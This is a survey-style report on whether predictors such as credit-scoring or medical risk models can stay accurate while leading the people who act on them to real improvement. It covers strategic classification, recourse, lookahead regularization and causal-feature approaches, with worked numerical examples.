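# Accuracy and Actionability: Whether a Predictor Can Be Accurate and Also Lead People to Better Outcomes

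## A predictor that people act on

Banks, schools, hospitals and employers use statistical models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, a student will graduate or a patient will have a heart attack. Such a model, called a *predictor*, takes facts about a person (*features*) and returns an estimate of an *outcome*. The organization that deploys it is the *decision-maker*. When the estimate determines who gets a loan or a place, the predictor is also the decision-maker's *rule*. Developers fit a predictor to records of people whose outcomes they already know and usually judge it by how far its estimates are from the actual outcomes.

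Once a lender publishes its score, applicants can see how likely the lender thinks they are to repay and work out what to change to improve their score. The lender wants accurate forecasts, but it also has reason to want those changes to make applicants better able to repay, since that makes them more valuable to the lender and leaves them better off. Developers ordinarily choose the predictor for its accuracy alone, and it is an open question whether that choice also serves the applicants who act on it.

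In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell anyone they refuse the principal reason for the refusal. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) proposed adding a table of changes that would reverse the decision. Its hypothetical applicant could go from five credit cards to three, cut a debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account. Such advice is called *recourse*, though Ustun and colleagues use the word for the ability to reverse the decision, which a person may lack if the model relies on something like age. Each change in the table would reverse the model's decision, but closing two credit cards may not make someone more likely to repay.

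Doctors also use predictors both to forecast and to give advice. Rosenfeld, Ravindranath and colleagues (2020), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, describe a doctor who consults a linear risk model, sees that alcohol has a negative weight for heart attacks, and suggests a daily glass of red wine. The weight may well improve the forecast, but the advice rests on a correlation and has little experimental support.

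### The basic game

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard account of how people act on a rule. It opens with an example from school admissions. Children from homes with many books do better at school, so counting the books should help an admissions office predict success. The count stops helping once parents hear about it and fill an attic with unread books. The field named after the paper studies classifiers (predictors that sort people into classes such as accept and reject) when the people being classified change their features, spending money or effort, to get a better decision.

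The game runs in a fixed order:

1. The decision-maker publishes a rule f, which assigns +1 (accept) or −1 (reject) to every possible set of features x.
2. Each person looks at the rule and picks new features x′ to make f(x′) − c(x, x′) as large as possible, where c(x, x′) is the cost of getting from x to x′.
3. The decision-maker applies the rule to the new features, and the outcomes follow.

The change a person makes in the second step is their *response*. Someone the lender would already accept has nothing to gain by changing, so they keep their features as they are. A rejected person gains 2 by going from −1 to +1, so they make the lowest-cost change that gets them accepted, provided it costs less than 2. Going further would cost more and bring no extra benefit, so people who respond tend to end up exactly at the threshold. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Linear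 Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* for linear rules when each feature has a fixed cost per unit of change.

All this assumes that people know the rule and respond to it in the best possible way. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) points out that most of the literature makes both assumptions and that people seldom have full information in practice. Most of the field's experiments also simulate the response. A program takes real or artificial records, uses an assumed cost function to compute how each person would change their record, and edits the records accordingly. Hardt and colleagues tested their method this way on review spam from a Brazilian social network, using a cost function they devised.

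At least one field experiment has measured how people respond to a predictor. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) built a smartphone app that imitates East Africa's digital lenders, which score borrowers on how they use their phones. They offered 1,557 people in Kenya money if the app classified them as, say, a high earner. When participants learned how the rule worked, the predictive performance of standard models fell by 23% on average. It fell by about 8% for a model that allowed for the measured difficulty of faking each behaviour. So people do change their behaviour in response to a predictor, at least when they are offered money and given clear instructions. The study's model leaves out behaviours that cause the outcome, so the result applies to faking, not self-improvement.

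Hardt and colleagues treat the problem with book counts as a case of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Under this law, a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original wording, in which statistical regularities tend to collapse "once pressure is placed upon" them for purposes of control. The law concerns how good the measure is and leaves open whether the people who aimed at it ended up better off, which is half of this report's question.

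A prediction can also make itself wrong when nobody is trying to game it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation system that forecasts the fastest way home from a concert, and so many drivers take that road that it jams. When deploying a model changes the data it is judged on, this is called *performative prediction*. The term comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges a high interest rate to cover it, and so makes default more likely. Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction. Developers who notice such a shift commonly retrain on the new data, which shifts the data again. If this process settles, the result is a *stable model*, which would stay the same if retrained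 on the data it induced. A stable model may not be the most accurate model available, because another model might be more accurate on the data that it would induce.

### Error before and after response

A predictor that people act on has two error rates. Write x and y for a person's features and outcome when the decision-maker gathered its data, and x′ and y′ for their features and outcome once they have responded to the rule. Then, for a classifier,

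- *error before response* is the probability that f(x) differs from y;
- *error after response* is the probability that f(x′) differs from y′.

Ordinary machine learning minimises the first. Hardt and colleagues aim at the second but assume that y′ always equals y, so they check the decision on the new features against the person's original outcome. That check is right for attics full of unread books, but it fails for an applicant who pays off a debt and becomes a safer borrower, because the outcome changes along with the features. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore use two formulas, one with the old outcome and one with an outcome drawn afresh for the new features. The definition above covers both cases, since y′ equals y when a response doesn't change the outcome.

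### Improvement and gaming

A response that makes the true outcome better is *improvement*. A response that raises the score and leaves the true outcome unchanged is *gaming*. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, made the distinction exact with a counterfactual: given that this person had features x, what would their outcome have been with features x′? Averaging over everyone gives the improvement a rule brings about,

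I(f) = (average outcome after people respond to f) − (average outcome before).

Miller and colleagues classify a rule as encouraging improvement if I(f) is above zero, and as encouraging gaming otherwise. Because I(f) is an average, a rule can count as encouraging improvement even when many of the people it applies to are gaming.

Which of the two a person does depends heavily on the features they change. Changing a *causal feature* alters the outcome, while a *proxy* is correlated with the outcome but does not cause it. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) gives a loan example in which income may directly affect whether someone repays, while education may only be correlated with repayment because social background affects both. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues,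 2025) uses the example of a company that screens software engineers. A rejected candidate can raise their score by taking a master's degree, which teaches them something, or by installing a tool that posts trivial changes every day to increase their activity on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code.

A proxy can be useful to lenders because they never observe every cause of repayment, and it can carry information about the causes they miss. In *Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023), the non-causal features correlate with unobserved causes, so they improve prediction beyond what the observed causes can do alone. A developer who looks only at error before people respond to the predictor therefore has good reason to include them.

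A harder problem is that improvement and gaming can change the features in the same way. Miller and colleagues give the example of a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Contributing may make people better engineers, or good engineers may just contribute more. Past records fit both explanations, because contributors are more skilled on average under either one. If an applicant learns of the rule and doubles their contributions, the company sees the same new number either way, but the applicant has become more skilled only if the first explanation is true. The company can't tell which is true by inspecting x′ more closely, so it has to wait for the outcome, run an experiment, or assume it knows what causes what.

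Sorting features into causes and proxies does not fully settle whether a rule will lead people to improve. Miller and colleagues construct a rule that uses only a proxy and still brings about improvement, because in their example people find it easier to change the cause and the proxy together than to change the proxy alone. Gaming is also not always cheating. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, avoid the word "gaming" when they discuss recourse, because a person may follow the lender's advice in good faith and still be no more likely to repay.

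### One lender, one threshold

Even if the lender could rule out gaming, so that every response was an improvement, its predictions might still become less accurate. Horowitz and Rosenfeld warn that any change in outcomes, including a change for the better, may hurt predictive performance. A small invented example shows how.

A lender scores applicants on a single feature, creditworthiness x, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. An applicant repays with probability x. The lender accepts everyone with x of at least 0.5, and no other rule has a lower error before applicants respond to it, because repayment and default are equally likely at 0.5. The lender errs when it rejects someone who would have repaid (probability x below the threshold) or accepts someone who defaults (probability 1 − x above it). Each probability averages 0.25 over its half of the applicants, so the overall error is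 0.25.

Now suppose applicants can respond to the predictor. Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant, and each rise of 0.1 in x reduces that benefit by 0.5. A rise of 0.2 cancels the benefit, so the applicants between 0.3 and 0.5, a fifth of the total, move up to 0.5. Before moving, their chances of repaying ranged from 0.3 to 0.5, with an average of 0.4. If they only game the predictor, those chances stay the same. If they truly improve, each repays with probability 0.5. Each entry in the table is a group's share of applicants times its average chance of error.

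| Applicants, by original x | Before response | After, if movers game | After, if movers improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 (rejected) | 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 (the movers) | 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.080 | 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.120 | 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.100 |
| 0.5 and above (accepted) | 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| **Total error** | **0.250** | **0.290** | **0.270** |

The rise to 0.29 comes from the 200 out of 1,000 applicants who move. The lender used to reject all 200, which was a mistake for the 80 who would have repaid. It now accepts them all and is wrong about the 120 who default, so it makes 40 more errors than before.

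The rise to 0.27 is stranger, because the applicants as a group really have become more creditworthy. Of the 200 who moved, a fifth of all applicants, 100 repay where only 80 would have before. The lender nevertheless makes 270 mistakes instead of 250. It was right about 60% of these people when it rejected them, but it is right about only half when it accepts them at the threshold, where each is equally likely to repay or default. Wrongful rejections fall from 125 to 45, while bad loans rise from 125 to 225. The lender could raise its threshold in anticipation, which would change the totals, but the effect does not depend on these particular numbers, since Fokkema and colleagues prove a general theorem of the same form.

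Researchers have given four answers to this puzzle that are hard to reconcile. Rosenfeld and colleagues treat it largely as a problem of choosing the right model, because several models can forecast about equally well but prompt very different actions. Góis and colleagues would build the predictor on causal features, so that the effort people put into their score also changes their outcome and, under certain conditions, leaves the predictor accurate. Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020) show in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* that the rule that predicts best may differ from the rule that improves outcomes most, in which case the decision-maker has to give up some accuracy or some improvement. Liu, Barocas and colleagues (2023) argue in *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* that accuracy is the wrong target for anyone who wants to help, because even a perfect forecast of an outcome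 rarely shows which action would change it.

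## The view that both goals can be met by choosing the right model

The doctor who recommends red wine is relying on one weight in one risk model. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that another model may forecast heart attacks about as well with different weights. If so, a developer can get both accurate forecasts and good advice by choosing the right model from among the accurate ones.

A prediction task often has many accurate models. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) gives the usual definition of the *Rashomon set* as all the models in a family whose error on the data is within a small tolerance ε of the lowest. According to *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025), the statistician Leo Breiman named it after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, which presents four conflicting accounts of a murder. Some researchers already search these sets for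 models that discriminate less, and one could search them in the same way for models that give better advice.

Such a choice can reduce accuracy only slightly, as an invented example shows. Suppose a hospital records each patient's wine consumption and income, which have a correlation of 0.9 because richer patients drink more wine. All variables, including heart risk, are scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The best linear forecast gives wine a weight of −0.3 and income no weight, and its mean squared error is 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. A second model gives income a weight of −0.3 and leaves out wine. The two forecasts differ by 0.3 times the gap between wine and income, which has a variance of 2 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2. The second model's error is therefore higher by 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.018, or about 2%. Only the first model would seem to give a doctor a reason to prescribe wine.

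### Lookahead regularization

Rosenfeld and colleagues automate the search for a model that meets both goals. *Regularization* adds a penalty to the training objective to steer training away from unwanted models. *Lookahead regularization* penalizes a model when the actions it prompts might leave people worse off. Higher values of the outcome y are better throughout.

The method starts from an assumption about how people use the model f. Each person moves in the direction that raises their own prediction fastest, which is the gradient of f:

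x′ = x + η Γ(∇f(x)).

Here η sets how far people move, and Γ excludes features they can't change, such as age. In a linear model the gradient is the list of weights, so everyone moves in the same direction.

The simplest way to reward good advice would be to let f forecast the results of its own advice. Training would then minimise

E[(ŷ − y)²] + λ E[y − ŷ′],

where ŷ is the forecast for the person as they are, ŷ′ = f(x′) is the forecast after they move, and λ is the weight on improvement. The penalty is the old outcome minus the predicted new one, so it shrinks as the predicted gain grows. (The paper prints the difference the other way round, which would reward harm.)

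Rosenfeld and colleagues reject this version for two reasons. A flexible f can lower the penalty by predicting excellent outcomes in regions with no data to test those predictions. Outcomes can also improve on average while some people end up worse off, which matters a great deal when the outcome is a heart attack.

They therefore train a second model, g, to evaluate the advice. For each new position x′, g returns an interval from ℓ′ to u′ that should contain the new outcome with a chosen probability τ. They can build g by fitting many models to resampled data and measuring the spread of their forecasts, or by estimating the upper and lower limits directly.

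The records describe people before they moved, but g has to be accurate where they end up. The developer can correct for this by reweighting the records. Because the response is simulated, the developer can compute everyone's new position and train a classifier to tell old positions from new ones. The classifier's output gives an estimate of w(x) = p′(x)/p(x), how many times as common people with features x will be after the response as before. A record with a weight of 3 then counts three times in the training of g.

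The final objective is

min over f of Σᵢ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ max{0, yᵢ − ℓ′ᵢ}.

The second sum adds a penalty whenever the lower end of the interval falls below the person's old outcome. If a patient's outcome is now 0.6 and g gives an interval of 0.5 to 0.9 for the new position, the penalty is 0.1, even though the middle of the interval, 0.7, is an improvement. If the interval is 0.62 to 0.78, which has the same middle, there is no penalty. Training therefore favours models that lead people to positions where the records support an improvement. Since f, g and the reweighting depend on one another, the algorithm updates them in turn over several rounds.

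The first sum measures error before response. Nothing in the objective asks how well f forecasts for people who have already followed its advice.

### Curves, wine and diabetes

Rosenfeld and colleagues ran three experiments, all with simulated responses. The first uses an artificial outcome, −x² plus noise, with most of the data to the left of the peak. When people take small steps, an ordinary model gives good advice and the penalty has no effect. With larger steps, the ordinary model sends people over the peak and down the other side, while lookahead corrects the advice but loses some accuracy. With very large steps, people land so far from the data that the intervals become unreliable, and lookahead fails too.

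The second experiment uses a public data set of wines, with 13 attributes for each wine and a quality score from 0 to 3. The data don't show how a wine's quality would change if its alcohol level were different, so the researchers fitted a richer model, with squared terms, to all the data and treated its output for an altered wine as the true quality. They drew an uneven sample of about 30% of the wines, held back a quarter of it for testing, and trained a linear predictor on the rest.

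When every attribute could change, the ordinary model's advice was fairly good because its weights roughly matched the main linear effects. Lookahead improved the wines further but predicted their quality less accurately. Lookahead did much better when only some attributes could change. Following the most accurate ordinary model would have made the wines worse on average and improved only about 40% of them. Lookahead raised that share to 100% with little or no loss of accuracy, and moderate values of λ reduced the prediction error.

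The fixed features explain the difference. People can't change a fixed feature, so training can adjust its weight to restore accuracy without changing the advice. In the hospital example, the model can forecast from income instead of wine, so it gives the doctor no reason to prescribe wine. Lookahead did much the same with the wines. It changed the weights on the changeable features a lot, sometimes reversing their sign, and compensated with small changes to the weights on the fixed ones. When every feature can be changed, any adjustment to the weights also changes the advice, so training can't restore accuracy this way. The approach should therefore work best where the fixed features carry much of the same information as the changeable ones.

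The third experiment predicts the progression of diabetes from ten features, two of which could change: body mass index and a noisy blood measurement labelled s1. Lookahead improved outcomes for more patients than the ordinary model did, and by a larger amount, at about the same accuracy. It did so by giving more weight to s1, which had little weight in the ordinary model because it added little to the forecast. The linear version of the ordinary model implied that everyone should reduce their body mass index, which Rosenfeld and colleagues note would also have improved outcomes.

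All of these improvements were measured using a fitted "ground truth" function. For the wines and the patients, that function was fitted to the same kind of records as the predictor. Using it assumes, for example, that differences between wines indicate what would happen if someone altered one wine. Lookahead relies on the same assumption, so the experiments could not have revealed that it was false. They do show that models with nearly equal accuracy can give very different advice. Rosenfeld and colleagues call the two data sets purely illustrative and warn that a wrong ground truth could hide arbitrarily bad outcomes.

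### Rewarding the right kind of change

Lookahead has to estimate which changes improve outcomes. In *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation* (Chen, Wang and Liu, 2020), the developer specifies this in advance by sorting features into three types. *Improvable* features affect the true outcome, *manipulable* features are ones people can change without affecting it, and *immutable* features are ones people can't change. Features whose effect is unknown count as manipulable. People then respond as in the basic game, where acceptance is worth 2 to them.

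Training minimises the sum of two risks:

P(h(x^M) ≠ y) + λ P(h(x^I) ≠ +1).

Here h is the classifier, x^M is a person's best response using only manipulable features, and x^I is their best response using only improvable ones. The first term is the error if everyone games the classifier. The second is the share of people who would still be rejected after improving as best they can. A very large λ produces a classifier that accepts everyone.

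For a linear classifier with weights w, Chen and colleagues work out exactly how people respond. A person who changes nothing needs a score w·x of at least 0. A person who can game the classifier needs an initial score of only −2√Ω_M, where Ω_M grows with the weights on manipulable features and shrinks as those features become harder to change. Honest effort similarly lowers the required score by 2√Ω_I. The objective therefore shifts weight from manipulable features to improvable ones. It does not remove manipulable features altogether, because they may still help the forecast, but Chen and colleagues prove that people will exploit any that keep a nonzero weight.

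They compared their classifier with an ordinary one and with one that drops all manipulable features. Each cell below gives three percentages: the error before people respond, the error if everyone games the classifier, and the share of people with an unfavourable true outcome whom the classifier would accept after honest effort.

| Data set | Ordinary | Manipulable features dropped | Chen and colleagues |
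|---|---|---|---|
| Credit (card default) | 29.5 / 34.7 / 43.7 | 29.7 / 29.7 / 40.8 | 29.6 / 29.4 / 55.5 |
| Adult (income) | 23.1 / 49.2 / 26.0 | 33.6 / 33.6 / 61.7 | 27.2 / 29.0 / 52.1 |
| German (credit risk) | 30.9 / 39.3 / 31.7 | 36.1 / 36.1 / 34.0 | 34.7 / 34.2 / 53.0 |
| Spambase (spam) | 7.1 / 38.9 / 27.5 | 10.2 / 10.2 / 16.9 | 14.4 / 14.7 / 39.8 |

The Credit row fits the optimistic view, since the error before response hardly changes and far more people can get accepted through honest effort. On the other three data sets, the classifier makes more errors before response than the ordinary one, about twice as many on Spambase, though it does much better once people start gaming. Dropping the manipulable features sometimes worked better, giving a higher acceptance rate on Adult (with wide variation between runs) and a lower error after gaming on Spambase. Chen and colleagues also found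 that raising λ generally increased both the acceptance rate and the error after gaming on all four data sets, so the developer still has to trade one off against the other.

Chen and colleagues call the third number the "improvement rate", but it counts the classifier's decisions, not people's outcomes. They prove that acceptances and good outcomes rise together under certain conditions, one of which is that the relation between features and outcome stays the same after people respond. One of their tests on artificial data suggests that the rate depends heavily on how features are sorted. When they labelled a manipulable feature as improvable, the ordinary classifier's improvement rate rose from 11.5% to 37.2%, apparently because gaming that feature now counted as honest effort.

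### Training for recourse

A third group of methods asks for less. They try to ensure that rejected people have affordable recourse, whether or not it helps them otherwise. Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *Learning Models for Actionable Recourse*, borrow a technique called adversarial training, which normally makes a model resist small changes to its inputs. They turn it around, so that small changes of a permitted kind can turn a rejection into an acceptance. Training minimises

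E[ℓ(g(x), y) + λ min over δ in Δ of ℓ(g(x + δ), 1)],

where g now stands for the model's score, ℓ is the prediction loss, and Δ is the set of changes a person could reasonably make. The second term is small when at least one change in Δ would bring the score close to acceptance. A further step uses held-out data to set the acceptance threshold so that, with high probability, at least a chosen share of people are accepted or have recourse.

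Ross and colleagues report that recourse became much more common without a sacrifice in performance, but their figures show losses in accuracy. On the Adult income data, the share of rejected people for whom a standard search found recourse rose from 21% to 50%, while accuracy fell from 83.0% to 78.7%. On bail data, the share rose from 32% to 100% and accuracy fell by only 1.4 points. On Compas, a data set of criminal defendants, recourse also reached 100%, but accuracy fell from 66.7% to 56.5%. The Compas model found 99% of the positive cases with a precision of only 56%, which implies that it approved almost everyone. Ross and colleagues themselves point out that approving everyone is a trivial way to guarantee recourse.

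Later methods sacrifice less accuracy to provide recourse. *Learning Decision Trees and Forests with Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) reports more recourse with no loss of accuracy for models built from decision trees. *CERBO* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026) uses gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees and are the most common kind of model for tabular data. On credit data from the scoring company FICO, the method raised the share of people who were accepted or could reverse a rejection from 54% to 99%, while accuracy fell from 73.4% to 72.8%. In a stricter test on the same data, a model from the XGBoost library was 72.8% accurate and gave 9% of rejected people a feasible way to reverse the decision, compared with 71.9% accuracy and 91% of rejected people for the CERBO model.

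This is the best evidence that accuracy leaves room to choose between models, because a model that offers recourse to almost nobody and one that offers it to almost everybody differ by less than one point of accuracy. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the evidence is about decisions and not outcomes.

They also explain why it can be hard for a developer to get the compromise they want by adjusting a weight such as λ. For example, model A might have an error of 20% and give no rejected person recourse, while model B has an error of 22% and gives recourse to half, and model C has an error of 23% and gives recourse to all. A lender that needs recourse for at least half of its rejected applicants should choose B. Yet if training minimises error plus λ times the share without recourse, it produces A when λ is below 0.03 and C when λ is above it, but never B. CERBO lets the developer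 request a recourse rate and adjusts the weight after each tree. In simulated deployments, it could guarantee recourse to 70% of rejected people in 11 of 12 settings, compared with 2 of 12 for the best earlier method.

Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, return to real improvement. They assume a known causal graph, which specifies how a change in one feature affects the other features and the outcome. They use it to compute the best action for each person, simulate the result, retrain the linear model on it, and repeat until the model is stable. On partly artificial loan data and on credit card records from Taiwan, the stable model had a lower loss after people responded than an ordinary model did, and its advantage grew as people responded more strongly. But on the loan data, the fully retrained model never became stable when responses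 were strong, so the researchers had to adjust it in small steps instead. Their objective included only the loss after people responded, so it did not directly reward improvement.

### Choosing among models that fit equally well

When many models fit the data equally well, a developer can choose one that gives better advice, but a person who follows that advice may fail under another model. For example, an applicant may spend a year meeting a lender's conditions and still be rejected because the lender has switched to an equally accurate model. Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, addresses this problem by looking for actions that would succeed under a whole set of competing models, within a fixed budget of effort.

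A more basic difficulty is how the developer knows which advice is good. When two models are equally accurate, their accuracy doesn't show which one gives better advice. Chen and colleagues rely on the developer to sort the features, and Avasarala and colleagues rely on a causal graph. Lookahead needs neither, but it assumes that the relation between features and outcomes stays the same however people change their features. This rules out hidden confounders, which are unrecorded factors that affect both the features and the outcome. Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test the assumption on the original records, and that the method could make outcomes worse where the assumption fails.

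In their red wine example, lookahead could shift weight from wine to income only because the invented hospital had recorded income. Suppose the hospital had not recorded it, and that wealth protects the heart while wine does nothing. Patients who drink more wine would still have healthier hearts on average, because they are richer. The interval model would learn from the same records, so it too would forecast a gain from an extra glass. Collecting more records of the same kind would narrow the interval around that forecast, and lookahead would recommend the wine with more confidence.

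## The view that a predictor built on causes meets both goals

The case for building predictors on causes is that when a score depends only on causal features, people can't raise it without changing something that affects the outcome. If the hospital's model left out wine and used only features that affect the heart, such as blood pressure, the correlation that patients' unrecorded wealth creates between wine and healthy hearts would no longer lead doctors to prescribe wine. The predictor should also stay accurate, because low blood pressure protects a patient whether it was always low or came down in response to the model, but the correlation with wine weakens as soon as poorer patients start drinking it on a doctor's advice.

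### Leaving the ambiguous region

Góis and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem. Their causal graph has the same structure as the earlier loan example. Causal features (income) and a factor the decision-maker never observes (social background) both affect the outcome directly. The unobserved factor also affects the proxies (education).

Suppose for now that chance plays no part, so a person's outcome is good whenever

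s(x_c, u) ≥ 0,

where x_c stands for the causal features, u for the hidden factor and s for some unknown function. Some values of x_c give a good outcome whatever u is, and others give a bad one. Between them lies the *ambiguous region*, where the outcome depends on u and a model that sees only x_c is bound to make mistakes.

The theorem assumes that s is continuous in the causal features and never falls when they change in the favourable direction, which is the same for everyone. It also assumes that a limited change can take anyone in the ambiguous region to a point where the outcome is good whatever u is, and that the effort a change takes is the distance moved. Then some classifier that uses only causal features has zero error after response, provided people are willing to move far enough. The distance they must be willing to move is at most the *max-gap*, the longest distance from any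 point in the ambiguous region to its upper edge.

This classifier puts its threshold at the upper edge, and the proof checks everyone in turn:

- People above the edge stay where they are. The classifier accepts them, and their outcomes are good.
- People in the ambiguous region start out rejected, but they can all afford to reach the edge. They stop there because it is the nearest point that gets them accepted, and their outcomes are now good whatever u is.
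- People below the region either stay put, in which case the classifier is right to reject them, or reach the edge and have good outcomes too.

The classifier is too strict for people as they were when the lender gathered its data, because it rejects some who would have succeeded. Those errors go away only if people change in response to the classifier.

An example from Góis and colleagues, retold here as a loan decision, shows how much the strictness matters. Applicants' incomes are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and half of the applicants have families who would help with payments. Those with family help repay if their income is at least −0.5, and the others repay if it is at least 0. The lender can't observe family help, so it can't tell from income alone whether someone with an income between −0.5 and 0 would repay. It does observe an education score, which is spread evenly from −1 to 1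 for applicants without family help and from 0 to 2 for those with it. Changing income or education by one unit takes one unit of effort, and applicants will put in up to 0.5 units to get the loan. Before anyone changes either feature, 62.5% of applicants would repay.

| Lender's rule | Error before response | Error after response | Share who repay after response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept if income is at least 0 | 12.5% | 0% | 75% |
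| Accept if income is at least −0.5 | 12.5% | 25% | 75% |
| Most accurate linear rule before response (uses income and education) | 7.7% | 16.2% | 71.1% |

The rule with a threshold of 0 at first wrongly rejects one applicant in eight. Everyone in the ambiguous region then raises their income to 0 and repays, so the errors disappear and repayment rises. With a threshold of −0.5, the lender still uses only a cause and starts with the same error rate, but applicants stop at −0.5, where those without family help default. Relying on causes therefore works only if the threshold is also high enough.

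The rule that uses education is the most accurate before applicants respond to it, because education helps predict who has family help. Nobody fakes their education in this example, since raising income is an easier way to pass. The rule goes wrong because it lets some educated applicants without family help stop raising their income before it is high enough for them to repay.

If applicants would spend only 0.2, the strict income rule would have an error of 7.5%, because many people in the ambiguous region couldn't reach the threshold. Góis and colleagues find, partly by a computer search, that this rule becomes the best linear rule once the budget reaches one third, where its error is about 4%. For smaller budgets, down to 0.2, a rule that also uses education does better.

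Their simulations show the same pattern. They generated data with one cause and one proxy, simulated people's responses, and searched for the linear classifier with the lowest error after people responded. The best classifier put less weight on the proxy as people's budget grew, and eventually none. When people had a larger budget than the developer had planned for, the classifier that used the proxy became less accurate, while the causal classifier did not. The researchers repeated this with real credit records, using income as the cause and age as the proxy, but they generated the hidden factor and the outcomes themselves. The simulations therefore confirm the mathematics but don't test whether real borrowers fit the causal graph.

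### When chance also matters

Real outcomes are rarely so tidy, and a borrower with a high income may still lose their job. Góis and colleagues therefore also consider a model that forecasts a probability. They measure its error by *cross-entropy loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, averaged over everyone. Let g be the true probability of a good outcome given the causal features and the hidden factor. Let f be the best model for the data before response, and f* the best model of the same family for the data that exist after people respond to f. The loss of f after response is then the sum of three parts:

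- *missing information*, E[KL(g ‖ f*)], which measures how far even the best refitted model is from the true probabilities;
- *transfer error*, E[g log(f*/f) + (1 − g) log((1 − f*)/(1 − f))], which is the price of using the old model instead of the refitted one;
- *noise*, E[H(g)], the uncertainty that would remain if the decision-maker could observe the hidden factor.

A causal model has no transfer error. The probability of repayment at a given income is the same before and after people respond, so refitting would change nothing. But the model leaves out the proxies, so it has less information about the hidden factor than a model that includes them. The lost information can't exceed the hidden factor's total uncertainty (entropy).

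A model that uses proxies misses less information, but its transfer error has no upper limit. Suppose a lender accepts applicants whose forecast probability of repayment is at least 99%, and people fake a proxy until they just reach that threshold. If only 60% of them repay, the average log loss of their forecasts is about 1.85 (using natural logarithms), compared with 0.67 for an honest forecast of 60%. At a threshold of 99.9% the loss is 2.76, and it keeps growing as the threshold approaches 100%.

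This result depends on how one measures error. Under cross-entropy, the penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit, but the lender makes the wrong decision about the same 40% of these people at either threshold. The error is also unlimited only in the worst case. In simulations by Góis and colleagues, when the proxy was much easier to change than the cause, the model that used the proxy did far worse than the causal model after people responded. When the cause was easier to change, the model that used the proxy did slightly better.

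### Two kinds of shift

Horowitz and Rosenfeld explain transfer error by separating two changes a response can cause. It can change the distribution of features, p(x), as when more applicants have high incomes. It can also change the relation between features and outcomes, p(y|x), so that people with a given set of features succeed more or less often than before.

Both shifts affect a model that uses only proxies. People who move to a new x′ keep their old outcomes, so the group at x′ becomes a mixture of original members and new arrivals. But a decision-maker who knows the original data and how people respond can work out that mixture and correct for it. If the causal features are independent of the hidden factor, only the first shift, known as *covariate shift*, affects a model that uses only causes. A model that uses both kinds of feature is somewhere in between.

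The independence condition is easy to miss. Suppose that family wealth helps people repay and also helps them earn more. Applicants who have always had a high income then tend to have wealthy families, while those who have just raised their income to the same level tend not to. The second group will repay less often than a lender would predict from its records, even though income does affect repayment. The causal graph of Góis and colleagues excludes this case because its hidden factor has no effect on the causal features, but in real lending, social background probably affects income as well as education. With such a link, the zero-error theorem would still hold, since people at the upper edge succeed whatever the hidden factor is, but the guarantee of no transfer error would fail.

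Using causal features may also lead people to change them to values for which the decision-maker has few records. Horowitz and Rosenfeld built an artificial example in which increasing a causal feature stops helping and starts to do harm outside the range of the original data. The best classifier in that example used only the proxy, because this kept people from increasing the causal feature too far. The example breaks the theorem's assumption that favourable changes never make the outcome worse.

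Their own method therefore keeps both kinds of feature. It estimates each person's new outcome from their new causal features and their original proxies, which still carry information about the hidden factor. It then retrains over ten rounds on data from people who have responded. One version also encourages people to move to places with few records to learn what happens there.

They tested the method on card fraud and spam data with simulated responses and outcomes. On the fraud data, the exploring version was 87.8% accurate after the simulated responses, compared with 78.4% for a method that anticipates gaming but assumes outcomes never change, and 66.7% for an ordinary classifier. The improvement rate was 12.2% with their method and less than 1% with the other two. On the spam data, they reversed the effect of one cause outside the original range. The method that anticipates only gaming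 then moved 7.2% of cases from a positive outcome to a negative one. Its estimated accuracy was 91.2%, but its actual accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 92.7% for the exploring version.

A model that used only causal features also improved with retraining, but by much less. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the causal model did not account for how people would respond. Still, it suggests that a developer who understands how people respond may do better by keeping the proxies and correcting for gaming than by discarding the proxies.

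### Learning a rule when people can improve

The zero-error theorem shows that a good classifier exists, but a decision-maker has to find it from a limited number of records. Attias, Blum and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *PAC Learning with Improvements*, assuming that every change people make is real. A fixed but unknown rule determines who is qualified, and each person can reach certain new positions. A rejected person moves to any position within reach that the published classifier accepts. If several are available, the theory uses the worst case, in which the person moves to one where they would be unqualified.

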